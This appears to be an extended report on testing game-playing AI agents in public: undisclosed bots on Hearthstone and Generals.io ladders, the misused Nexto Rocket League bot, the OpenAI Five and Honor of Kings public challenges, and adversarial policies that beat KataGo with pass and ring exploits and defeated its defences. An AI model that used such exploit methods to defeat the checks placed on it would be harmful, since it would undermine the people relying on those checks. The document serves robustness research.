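The agent could do nothing until a person pressed a key, so the person could reliably end a session without depending on software. To turn this into real oversight, the researchers could have given the person a few conditions for halting play, such as the sale of a whole team or two client failures in a row. The person would not have needed to judge every move, and the researchers could have reported the halted games separately. Without such conditions, the fact that a human carried out every action is almost no evidence of how well anyone supervised the agent.

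### Blizzard's permission and the other seven players

The paper's ethics statement says the researchers used their own account and had no commercial purpose. It does not mention telling opponents about the agent or asking Blizzard for permission. The 392 games had 2,744 opponent slots, though some people will have filled more than one.

Blizzard's (2024) licence agreement for its games prohibits bots, which it defines as software that controls a game automatically without the company's express authorisation. It separately prohibits unauthorised software that "facilitates the gameplay" and unauthorised programs that collect information from the game. An agent could therefore break the agreement even if a person presses the keys and the game is arguably not under automatic control. The agreement also limits players to personal entertainment, which may not cover a research project.

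Ma and Wang say in their defence that the shortcut keys and the hints based on the game state are features of the game's official plug-in. They do not identify the plug-in or the server, and terms can differ between regions. Even if Blizzard had approved the plug-in, that approval might not cover a controller that passes the game state to an outside agent and relays all its moves. Under Blizzard's *Anti-cheating Agreement* (2016), the company alone decides whether a program enables cheating. Blizzard does not appear to have commented on the agent, so it is unclear whether the company would have allowed the experiment.

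Blizzard runs some bots itself. According to an update quoted in *Say goodbye to Blizzard Bots in Standard!*, a thread on its forum, the company removed its bots from one ranked ladder but kept them in Battlegrounds games for new and lower-ranked players, where they help with matchmaking. One player in the thread wondered whether the bots they kept meeting had been Blizzard's. If players cannot tell the company's bots from other people's, their reports are less useful for finding the unauthorised ones.

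The harm in the Hearthstone case was probably small. Some people lost rating points to a machine, and some had a match disrupted. Near the top of the ladder, the agent also took a leaderboard place that people work hard to earn. The researchers could have asked Blizzard for a separate, visibly labelled account, although the label would have changed how people played against the agent.

### Generals.io, where bots are welcome

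Generals.io is a browser game in which players move armies across a grid, see only the area around their own territory and try to capture the opponent's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports on an agent that learned the game by self-play alone. Between 8 April and 8 June 2026, the agent played 1,147 rated one-on-one games on the public ladder and won 82.5% of them. One of its two accounts came first in each of the ten weekly standings that overlapped with the trial.

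The researchers used the same frozen policy throughout, so the results come from one agent, whereas the Hearthstone rating combines results from many versions. They also released replays of all the rated games, so outsiders can check the record.

They had much less trouble with the gap between simulation and live play, mainly because the rules are simpler. They tested their simulator by replaying 10,000 ranked games and comparing the board with the game's own engine after every turn, and every game matched. They blame only one loss on a technical fault, a failed connection during an unrated game against another bot. Their agent, which trained against itself, could also handle people, though an accurate simulator does not guarantee this.

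The trial also included many games against the same strong opponent, which AlphaStar's lacked. Mithraaaa, whom the community considers the best player of all time, played the agent 256 times up to September 2026 and lost 189 of those games. It is unclear whether Mithraaaa knew the opponent was an agent or was looking for a trick that would work every time. Still, losing almost three-quarters of so many games suggests that the agent had no easy exploit.

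The game's developers encourage people to build bots. One of them, Zhou, announced an official bot interface in *generals.io Bot API*, along with a server where bots could play against humans and more than 200,000 replays to train on. Straka and colleagues connected their agent through the public bot interface, so they did not have to disguise it as a person using a browser.

A bot can have permission to play on a ladder without its opponents knowing that it is a bot. The paper's supplement describes no rule requiring bots on the ladder to be labelled. The researchers marked the bots they recognised in their list of opponents, but they warn that the other 14,613 players in their data may include more. One of their own accounts was named L_7d_gae90_30k_ema, which a programmer might recognise as the label of a training run, and the other was named Average Joe. According to the site's *Version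 History* (2025), the menu for two-against-two games mentions bots and moderators can disable the accounts of rule-breakers, but neither measure tells people in a one-on-one match whether their opponent is a bot.

The researchers used two accounts to collect games twice as fast. As a result, the agent played 31 rated games against itself, and the researchers excluded these from their analysis. A site could prevent this by limiting each bot to one account or by stopping the matchmaker from pairing accounts with the same owner.

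Lichess, a chess site, handles bots more carefully. Its registered bots may play rated games, but they cannot enter tournaments, join the pools from which the site matches players, or appear on leaderboards. They play by sending and accepting challenges, so a person agrees to each game against a bot. The disadvantage for researchers is that people who choose to play a bot are not a random sample, and they know their opponent is a bot.

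Lichess's rules would also prohibit the human role in the Hearthstone project. In a real-time game between people, players may not use a chess engine or take anyone's advice, so a person who relayed an engine's moves would be cheating even if they moved every piece by hand.

### Nexto and the loss of control after release

Rocket League is a form of football played with cars. Its studio, Psyonix, lets players practise against bots. The team behind RLGym, a toolkit for training such bots, used reinforcement learning to create one called Nexto and released it publicly. According to MMOBomb's *Not Only Can Players Beat Me In Rocket League*, Nexto did not learn while it played, and the team's software for running it did not work in online matches.

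In late 2022, bots began to appear in ranked games. One of RLGym's developers, quoted by Kotaku, said someone had taken Nexto from its public repository and built separate tools to use it online. The restriction to offline play was in the surrounding software, not the network, so the new tools could run Nexto without it. The team could not recall the copies, monitor them or send out a corrected version.

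Nexto took rare skills to build, but people with very little skill could use it. Aech, another member of the RLGym team, called it "exceptionally hard to make" in a public discussion quoted in PC Gamer's *Uh oh, people are now using AI to cheat in Rocket League*. That difficulty made many similar bots unlikely, though Aech expected someone to train a better one. Nexto's developers planned to keep its successor within their own group. This was the most effective control they had left, but it meant honest players could not practise against the new bot.

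Some players recognised Nexto by its style. One of them, quoted in Slashdot's *Cheaters Hacked an AI Bot and Beat the Rocket League Elite*, said it would wait for the ball to drop, catch it on the roof of the car and dribble it perfectly towards the goal. But very good human players can do similar things. *Rocket League AI Bot Deployed By Cheaters In Ranked* describes a YouTuber who pretended to be Nexto in ranked matches to see whether people could tell the difference, and concludes that it is hard. A studio that banned accounts just for playing like a bot would risk punishing some of its best players.

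The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Bots Used for Cheating in Rocket League Competitive Matches* (2023), classifies the case as harm to the gaming community because the bots undermined fair competition. Nexto played well, as its developers intended, and the harm came from people using it where the rules forbade it.

### Reports, bans and anti-cheat software

Psyonix said little for several weeks, and players complained about the silence. Then a studio representative, Psyonix_Devin (2023), announced that Psyonix had acted against a number of accounts. The representative said these should include the vast majority of accounts that had used bots since late 2022. The studio also restored "Cheating" as a reason for reporting a player and promised more anti-cheat technology. The representative said Psyonix preferred not to comment on security matters until it was ready to act.

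Blizzard is even more guarded about Hearthstone. In a forum post about a rise in bots, it said it had banned hundreds of thousands of accounts that year but would not explain its investigations, because the details help cheaters. That secrecy is reasonable, but it leaves players unable to judge whether the enforcement works. According to the Hearthstone Dev Tracker, Blizzard's developers have told players that their reports are useful, but said they had not had time to build a system that tells players when someone they reported has been banned.

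Large numbers of bans do not show how many bots remain. Out of Cards quotes Blizzard's announcement that it had acted against more than 135,000 accounts in a single wave, targeting the bots that players were most likely to meet. That priority is sensible, but it could easily miss a lone research account near the top of a ladder. Banning accounts in waves also means that a bot the studio has already identified may keep playing until the next wave.

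The early bans did not keep bots out of Rocket League's ranked matches. Professional players later campaigned for anti-cheat software, after more than a year of meeting bots at the highest ranks. Hotspawn's *Vatira calls for action* reports that many leading players had given up ranked matches and were practising offline or in private games. These later bots may not have been copies of Nexto.

On 28 April 2026, the studio made the program Easy Anti-Cheat compulsory for online play on PC. According to Rocket League (2026), the program analyses behaviour, uses players' reports and flags repeat offenders. If it detects cheating during a match, it cancels the match without changing anyone's rating. This protects opponents immediately, whereas a ban only prevents later games. The studio also said it had made ban waves more frequent and would introduce a much more accurate way of detecting bots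 within the quarter.

The change also hurt players who had never cheated, because community modifications no longer work in online matches. The most popular of these, BakkesMod, had more than 750,000 daily users, according to PC Gamer's *Easy Anti-Cheat arrives in Rocket League*, and its developers ended the project. The studio is adding several of BakkesMod's features to the game, and players can still use other modifications offline if they turn off the anti-cheat program.

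## Open public challenges: OpenAI's Dota 2 bots and Tencent's Honor of Kings AI

In an open public challenge, people know they are playing an agent and may try anything to beat it. OpenAI ran two such challenges with agents for Dota 2, in 2017 and 2019, and the Chinese company Tencent has run several with agents for its mobile game Honor of Kings. Consent is simpler than in a blind trial, because every player has chosen to face a machine. Unlike AlphaStar's opponents, players can also come back and try the same trick again.

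Both games are multiplayer online battle arenas. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along fixed lanes towards the enemy base, and towers fire at attackers who come near. Players earn gold by killing creeps and opponents, and spend it on items. In a full match, two teams of five try to destroy the main building (the Ancient in Dota 2) in each other's base.

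### A bot that beat professionals and lost to visitors

OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent played a one-against-one version of the game, in which a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. It learned mostly by self-play. In August 2017, OpenAI tested it against professionals during The International, the game's world championship. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot lost one of nine games on Monday. On Wednesday it beat Arteezy, a top player, 10–0, and on Thursday it beat SumaiL, the leading one-against-one player, 6–0. SumaiL called Thursday's version unbeatable, but he won two of three games against Wednesday's version.

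The bot lost on Monday to a professional named Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand early and used it to recover health during a fight. The bot was good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with an early wand. In training, it could choose only from a few dozen item combinations that OpenAI had listed. The team added Pajkatt's combination to the list and continued training.

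OpenAI also set up about 50 computers at the event and invited visitors to beat the bot any way they could. Visitors played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit. OpenAI generally attributes these to the bot becoming confused in situations very different from those it had seen. It does not explain each one, but the likely reasons are fairly easy to infer.

One trick was to walk behind the bot's outer tower, attract its creeps as they appeared, and repeat this until dozens were chasing the player around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell. The bot had trained against copies of itself, with rewards for killing creeps and staying healthy as well as for winning. Those copies had little reason to leave the lane and run from a crowd of creeps, so the bot probably never learned how to respond.

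Other visitors bought two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, that made them much faster than the bot at the start. They could chase it down for an early kill and then needed only one more kill to win. This resembles Pajkatt's win. If OpenAI's list didn't include the pair, no copy of the bot could have bought it.

Some players killed the bot at the start of the game by landing three to five razes, the hero's damaging blasts, in quick succession. The bot used razes itself but may have lacked practice against opponents who risked everything on them so early. This method took great skill. The players who managed it were rated 6,000 to 7,000 MMR, at a time when 58% of players were below 3,000. Pulling creeps and buying the two items look much easier to copy.

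OpenAI did not publish how many of the games people won, so the event showed that the bot had flaws but not how often players could exploit them. Szymon Sidor, one of the bot's developers, said in Y Combinator's podcast *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017) that the team had expected exploits and that professionals were mainly interested in improving their own play. Professionals therefore had less reason than the visitors to look for odd ways to win, so a record against them is weak evidence of robustness.

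Professionals could also catch up through ordinary practice. Within three months of the championship, one of them had played the bot hundreds of times and was winning 20% to 30% of games. According to Sidor, this player had become about as good as the bot at its own style of play, rather than finding an exploit.

### The fault that was partly a strategy

At about 1 pm on the Wednesday, three hours before Arteezy was due, OpenAI's staff tried the latest version of the bot. It lost a lot of health in the first wave, the opening clash between the two sides' creeps, and their semi-professional tester declared it completely broken. The team had reason to suspect a bug, because a few engineers had stayed up all night after Monday's loss to change the training run and were so tired that two people had to check every edit. The team considered a rollback.

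The tester then attacked the weakened bot to show how easy it was to kill, but lost five times before he worked out how to beat it. The bot had learned to bait its opponents into attacking by taking damage, and then to beat them. OpenAI had not directly rewarded this behaviour. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Y Combinator that baiting was a bad strategy against a very good player, but presumably worked against the other bots in training.

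The team combined two versions of the bot, with Monday's version playing the first wave and the new one taking over afterwards. A full rollback would have lost the new version's much better play in the rest of the game, while using the new version throughout would have given a patient professional an early advantage. The team finished 20 minutes before the match. Nobody was sure how the new version would play from a position the old one had created, so Sidor stood next to Arteezy, ready to distract him at the moment of the switch.

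The joined version won its three games. Meanwhile, the new bot learned to counter baiting through three more hours of self-play, which made baiting useless against its own copies. The team then let Arteezy play this version, which also won.

The visible loss of health was not enough to tell a bug from a strategy. The tester's repeated games were much better evidence, because they showed that the behaviour worked and that a good player could eventually punish it. The episode also shows that a team may have little time for such tests. Brockman pointed out that a clever engineer cannot fix a training run at the last minute, as they could with ordinary software, because the bot needs time to learn from any change.

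### OpenAI Five Arena

For the full game, OpenAI built OpenAI Five, in which five copies of one network each control a hero. It could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes. After it beat OG, the world champions, OpenAI opened it to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019 to learn to what extent people could exploit it or reliably beat it. Players could also have it as a teammate, and did in most games.

The agent stayed frozen throughout. In a Reddit discussion hosted by their colleague nadipity, the developers said they had exported a fixed version a few days earlier. Training continued, but they said the improvement was too small to justify the technical risk of switching.

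Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that the agent played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams, which gives the widely reported win rate of 99.4%. However, OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Without them, the agent's loss rate was

42 / (7,257 − 3,140) = 42 / 4,117 ≈ 1.0%

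People therefore won about one completed game in 100, compared with one in 170 if abandoned games count.

The best estimate is between 0.6% and 1.0%, because both ways of treating abandoned games skew the result. Most people who left early were probably losing, so excluding all their games makes the agent look weaker than it was. But some left straight after the choice of heroes, before play began, and counting those games makes it look stronger. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives 4,075 wins, which excludes abandoned games, alongside the 99.4%, which includes them.

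Human teams took 459 games, or just over six hours, to beat OpenAI's bots for the first time. The winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, according to ONE Esports. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that only three teams had won after 1,000 games. Another 26 teams won for the first time in the remaining 6,257 games, or about four per 1,000 games. If players learned from one another over the four days, it did not help many more teams win.

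One team won ten times, which leaves 32 wins for the other 28 successful teams, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) credits three other teams with three wins in a row, but the totals allow at most two. A team with a 1% chance in each game would almost never win ten in a row, so the team with ten wins had found a method that kept working.

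### How the ten-win team played

The team avoided fights and attacked buildings in separate lanes, a tactic that Dota players call split-pushing. They also killed the agent's creeps before they could reach the team's base, which weakened the agent's attacks because buildings in Dota 2 are harder to damage without creeps nearby. The players used invisibility to escape, which the agent handled badly. They bought items suited to destroying buildings, and because the agent was slow to defend its Ancient, they could finish the game quickly once they reached it.

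This weakness fits how the agent trained. Early versions of OpenAI Five relied on large group fights and fell behind when opponents avoided them. Later versions were more flexible but still learned only from games against themselves and older versions. Du, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Diverse Policies in MOBA Games via Macro-Goals*, attribute the weakness to the agent following much the same strategy in every match. They count nine wins for the team.

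Some of the agent's behaviour was hand-written, including how it chose items to buy. Brockman tweeted during the event that these scripted parts were a clear weakness that more training would not fix, but he thought the agent could learn to deal with invisibility. Programmers can edit a script directly, but to improve learned behaviour they would have to give the agent more suitable experience.

The 115 players who beat the agent had an average rating of 6,500 MMR, according to GamesBeat. Brockman concluded that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written bots. The ratings support his conclusion, but only for the four days of the event. There was a repeatable method for beating the agent, and less skilled players might have learned it with more time.

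OpenAI Five seems to have been harder to exploit than the one-against-one bot, probably partly because OpenAI varied its training more. It randomised the heroes in each game and the items they bought, which would have exposed the agent to many more of the unusual situations that had confused its predecessor. But the games and the players were different, so we cannot tell from the two events how much the extra variety helped.

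### Surgery and retirement

Dota 2's publisher, Valve, regularly changes the game, and OpenAI kept extending what its agent could observe and do. Training a new agent after each change would have been too slow and expensive. Instead, the team altered the existing network and continued training it, a process they called surgery. They did this more than 20 times in ten months, and moved the agent to a new version of the game eight days before the match against OG.

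The aim was for the agent to play exactly as well after the change as before. Suppose that part of the network calculates y = Wx, where x is a list of numbers describing the game and W is a table of learned weights. To add new information x′, such as the time until certain creeps appear, the engineers gave it weights of zero:

y = Wx + 0 · x′ = Wx

At first, the new information has no effect on the agent's play. As training continues, the zeros change if the information proves useful.

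New rules and actions change the game itself, so where possible the team introduced them in a small share of training games and gradually raised that share to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, they went back and raised the share more slowly.

Surgery could also help correct odd behaviour. An early version of OpenAI Five often placed wards, items that reveal part of the map, in whatever direction it was walking. OpenAI suspected that one part of the network was choosing both where to walk and where to put the ward, so the developers split that part into two identical copies that could then learn separately.

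Surgery sometimes failed without an error message. In the discussion hosted by nadipity, the developers said this had happened many times, and that the agent would suddenly behave very strangely after training restarted. A studio that uses surgery therefore needs to test the agent's play after every operation, even if the software runs normally. Training also became unstable in the weeks before the OG match, and the team had to undo many recent changes and resume from an earlier saved version.

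Repeated surgery may also have limited the agent's strength. After the Arena, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game. Within two months, and with about a fifth of the computing power, it could beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. Not all of this gap is due to surgery, because the new agent also benefited from what the team had learned in the meantime. Still, a studio that updates one agent through years of patches would be wise to compare it occasionally with one trained from scratch.

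One of the main reasons OpenAI ended public access was that the agent would have needed more training after every patch, although running a single game took only 32 processor cores. During the Arena, the developers said they hoped Valve would not release a patch before the event closed. They also saw little research value in further competition after the victory over OG.

### The public tests in Honor of Kings

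Tencent owns Honor of Kings and built the agents, so it could put them directly into the game. Its first large public test took place at ChinaJoy, an event in Shanghai, from 2 to 5 August 2019. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the one-against-one agent lost 4 of 2,100 matches. Entrants had to be ranked players, and anyone who beat the agent received a smartphone worth $600.

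The 2,100 matches were closer to eight smaller tests than one large one, because they cover eight heroes, each trained separately. The agent lost two of its 221 matches as Sun Wukong, one of 221 as Han Xin and one of 79 as Hou Yi. It won every match with the other five, but this doesn't show that it would never lose with them. For example, its record of 256 wins in 256 matches as Hua Mulan is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 1.2%.

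A much larger test of the five-against-five game ran from 1 to 5 May 2020. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the results for an agent that could play 40 heroes. The agent won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7%. Only players at about the highest rank could enter, and they could play as often as they liked. Winners received an honorary title and rewards in the game.

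Tencent released the relevant version of the game on 29 April and switched on the entrance to the mode at midnight on 1 May. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions this switch only in passing, but such a switch is useful for oversight because it lets an operator choose when people start meeting the agent and, if necessary, stop new matches without waiting for a patch.

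The paper puts the true win rate between 97.66% and 97.74%, but this range assumes the matches were independent. People could play repeatedly, so a few groups with a successful method may have accounted for many of the agent's 14,767 losses. The paper counts matches rather than players and does not show how the losses were distributed. Its results are therefore less informative for finding exploits than the Arena results, despite covering almost 90 times as many matches.

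In April 2021, Tencent used another public test to compare three agents. One had learned by imitating people and another by ordinary reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues designed the third to vary its strategy. It received an extra reward for pursuing goals that a separate model had learned from top players' games, such as moving to a certain area or collecting certain resources. Players knew that they faced an AI but not which one. The imitation agent won 93.10% of its matches, the ordinary reinforcement learning agent 97.77% and the third agent 97.81%.

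The imitating agent lost about three times as often as the other two, a clear difference over about 150,000 matches. The gap of 0.04 percentage points between the other two is too small to show that either is better, because chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.1 points if each played about 50,000 matches.

The test was also poorly suited to showing whether a more varied agent is harder to exploit. Random assignment made the comparison fair, but it stopped players from choosing one agent and repeatedly trying the same trick against it. To test this, the researchers would have needed to let some players face the same agent many times and track whether their results improved.

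### Why the win rates are not comparable

OpenAI Five's 99.4% is higher than the 97.7% of Tencent's agent in 2020, but this does not make it the better or more robust agent. The conditions were too different:

| | OpenAI Five Arena, 2019 | Honor of Kings, 2019 | Honor of Kings, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Five against five | One against one | Five against five |
| Heroes | 17 | 8 | 40 |
| Who could enter | Anyone | Ranked players | Players at about the highest rank |
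| Incentive | Place on a public leaderboard | Smartphone for a win | Title and game rewards for a win |
| Matches | 7,257 | 2,100 | 642,047 |
| Agent's loss rate | 0.6% (1.0% of completed games) | 0.2% | 2.3% |

The entry rules probably matter most. The people who beat OpenAI Five were mostly very strong players, so its loss rate would have been higher if OpenAI had admitted only players like them. Rewards also encourage people to keep trying, and a larger choice of heroes gives them more possible strategies. Results varied by opponent even within Honor of Kings, where the 2020 agent lost 2 of 42 matches against professional teams. That is about twice its loss rate against the public, although 42 matches are too few for a precise estimate.

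### How many testers it takes to find a flaw

The number of different people who take part can matter more than the number of matches. Suppose that a share p of players would find a particular flaw if they tested the agent. The probability that n testers all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each tester has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. AlphaStar's final version played 90 games, so it met at most 90 different people. The chance that all 90 would miss the flaw is 0.999⁹⁰, or about 91%. With 3,193 testers, the number of teams in the Arena, the chance is 0.999³¹⁹³, or about 4%.

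This calculation treats each team as a single tester. It also assumes that testers are a random sample of players, work independently and play long enough to find whatever they are capable of finding. The Arena did not fully meet these conditions. Its volunteers were probably keener than most players, and they discussed the agent's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord. Both factors should have made them more likely to find weaknesses.

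However, the teams played only 2.3 games each on average. If only a tenth of the teams that could find the flaw kept playing for long enough, p would fall to one in 10,000, and the chance that every team missed it would rise to about 73%. Some flaws may also be so unlike normal play that no person would think of them. An adversarial policy has a better chance of finding those because it can practise against its target for far longer than a person can.

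Results over months could differ quite a lot from those over four days. The professional who learned to beat the one-against-one bot needed hundreds of games. Had the Arena stayed open, the ten-win team's method might have spread through videos and guides until average players could use it. OpenAI might also have retrained the agent to resist it. Players began sharing ideas during the four days they faced a frozen agent, but that was too little time to show how much they would learn or whether the developers could keep up.

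All these challenges measured harm only as lost matches. That made sense for agents that could do little but play, especially in the Arena, which had its own servers and leaderboard. A win rate would not show whether an agent had insulted its opponents or spoiled the game for people who had not chosen to face it.

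## Laboratory attacks on superhuman game agents

OpenAI Five's loss rate of about 1% is an average over thousands of teams, most of which probably played ordinary Dota. An agent with the same average could still lose every game to one particular opponent. If v is the agent and p(o) is the share of its games that it plays against opponent o, its average win rate is

average(v) = Σ p(o) · P(v beats o)

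Its worst case is the lowest win rate against any possible opponent, including those it has never met:

worst(v) = min P(v beats o)

An opponent that always beats the agent but appears in only one game in 10,000 lowers the agent's average win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. A high average is therefore poor evidence about the worst case, and the worst case matters a great deal if other players can copy that opponent.

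Researchers look for such opponents by training an adversarial policy. They keep the agent under attack, the victim v, fixed and train an adversary α to maximise its expected win rate against v alone:

α* = argmax P(α beats v)

The adversary only has to beat one fixed victim. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a paper on the bluffing game Liar's Poker, explains that because the victim never changes, it acts like part of the game's rules, and a small network may be enough to learn how to beat it. Training can miss a better adversary, so the victim's true worst case may be worse than its results against the trained one.

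### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They could run KataGo's network on any position and see which moves it rated highly, but they could not see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

Their adversary began with random play and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early, weak versions from KataGo's training archive. Each time it began to win regularly, the researchers switched to a stronger version or let KataGo look further ahead.

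The game ends when both players pass in turn, and the first exploit took advantage of this. Under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had mostly trained with, a few stray enemy stones can stop a player's territory from counting, even if they could not escape capture. The adversary secured one corner, scattered stones across KataGo's much larger area and passed. KataGo then passed too, and lost when the score was counted. The adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead.

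*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit, because people would have scored those games as wins for KataGo. The researchers blocked the attack with a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness.

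### The ring that KataGo fails to defend

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the other player captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it.

The second adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. If it fills the last empty point next to the ring, it captures the whole ring and usually wins. KataGo has many chances to prevent this, most simply by capturing the small group inside, but it rates the ring as nearly indestructible and plays elsewhere.

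KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers this estimate only one move before the capture. An operator who used the program's confidence as an alarm would therefore get the warning too late.

Looking ahead helps, but not enough. KataGo's search budget is measured in visits, roughly the number of continuations it simulates before each move. The adversary used 600 visits throughout:

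| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any person at 4,096 visits. At 10 million, it can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so no live game could use that much search. The adversary's win rate against KataGo at 10 million visits is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is high for a player this weak at ordinary Go. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. A later estimate is 10%, because it assumes that KataGo's training used more compute.

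### An amateur learns the method

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the second adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. The adversary's wins against KataGo therefore came from exploiting a specific weakness in its play rather than from general skill.

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. Without a computer's help during play, he won 14 of 15 games against a bot that used a version of KataGo and was the strongest then available on the Go server KGS. In the other game he also captured the ring, but the bot had enough points left to win. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, a handicap that would almost certainly let a professional beat anyone.

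Ordinary Go skill gets people much less far against KataGo. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, became the first person to win a series against it, as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports. But he had a two-stone head start, and his first win took 290 moves and almost five hours, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). Pelrine played an older version, so the results are not directly comparable, but the gap between receiving two stones and giving KataGo nine is very large.

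TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* quotes Pelrine as saying the method was "not completely trivial, but it's not super-difficult" to learn. A post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023) mentions an earlier success by a player ranked 5 kyu, an intermediate amateur level. Players of ordinary skill can therefore copy the ring attack, yet nobody is known to have used it in the three years KataGo had been public. The positions it requires rarely arise between people, so even a large number of players had little chance of finding it by playing normally.

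The attack also works on other Go programs. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero, probably because he understood the idea and could adapt it. A studio that keeps its agent private could still be vulnerable if someone can study a similar public agent.

### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One of their standards was that an agent should be "human-robust", meaning that a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in a game and consistently get a much better result.

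KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already tried the first defence, training on examples of the attack. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started with a ring attack under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found more variants. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 test games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

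For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the victim partly against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved victim, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final victim reliably beat all the earlier adversaries when it used enough search.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that could fail on large groups. The researchers trained a new agent with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

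None of the defences withstood new attacks:

| Defended agent | New attack | Agent's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's training compute as a share of the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
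| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Ring, continued from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, which a person would not do. KataGo then cannot recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier board position, and the adversary brings a dead group back to life.

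The last percentage in the table is high because the transformer had relatively little training and the attack's total includes training the original adversary. Adapting that adversary took about 73% as much compute as training the transformer. Since the attack also works on a transformer, convolutional networks alone are unlikely to explain the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead.

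### Robustness since 2024

KataGo has become stronger since these tests. KataGo's training site announced new networks in March and April 2026, but there seem to be no published attacks on them, so it is unclear whether the ring weakness remains. KataGo's May software release, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), added experimental support for training transformers. The 2024 results give little reason to expect transformers alone to fix the weakness.

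Evidence from other games is mixed. *Beyond Reasoning* found that opponents trained to beat its Liar's Poker agent had a harder time as the agent gained more self-play. This is a counterexample to the idea that self-play always leaves a weakness that is easy to exploit, though the opponents used a simple learning method and a stronger attack might have done better.

Training against a varied population of opponents also seems to help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that league training, which DeepMind also used for AlphaStar, can make agents harder to exploit. But the improvement depends on the method. An opponent built to beat an agent trained with one standard two-player algorithm still won more than 90% of their games.

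Cooperative agents have a similar problem. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with an adversarial partner. The researchers used a method designed to avoid partners that simply sabotage the game. The agent relied on both players moving clockwise around each other, a habit a human teammate may well not share.

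Finding weaknesses may also be getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that, without training an adversary, searches for situations in which an agent plays badly. Attackers could use such a tool, and studios could use it to test agents before release.

### What a patch closes

The two repairs to KataGo had different results because one was a rule and the other was training on examples. The rule against early passing covered every case of the mistake, since the conditions for a safe pass could be stated exactly. Nobody wrote an equivalent rule for rings. Wu instead trained the network on examples, and it learned to handle those without learning the general idea that a ring can be captured. People find the later variants of the attack about as easy to defend against as the original.

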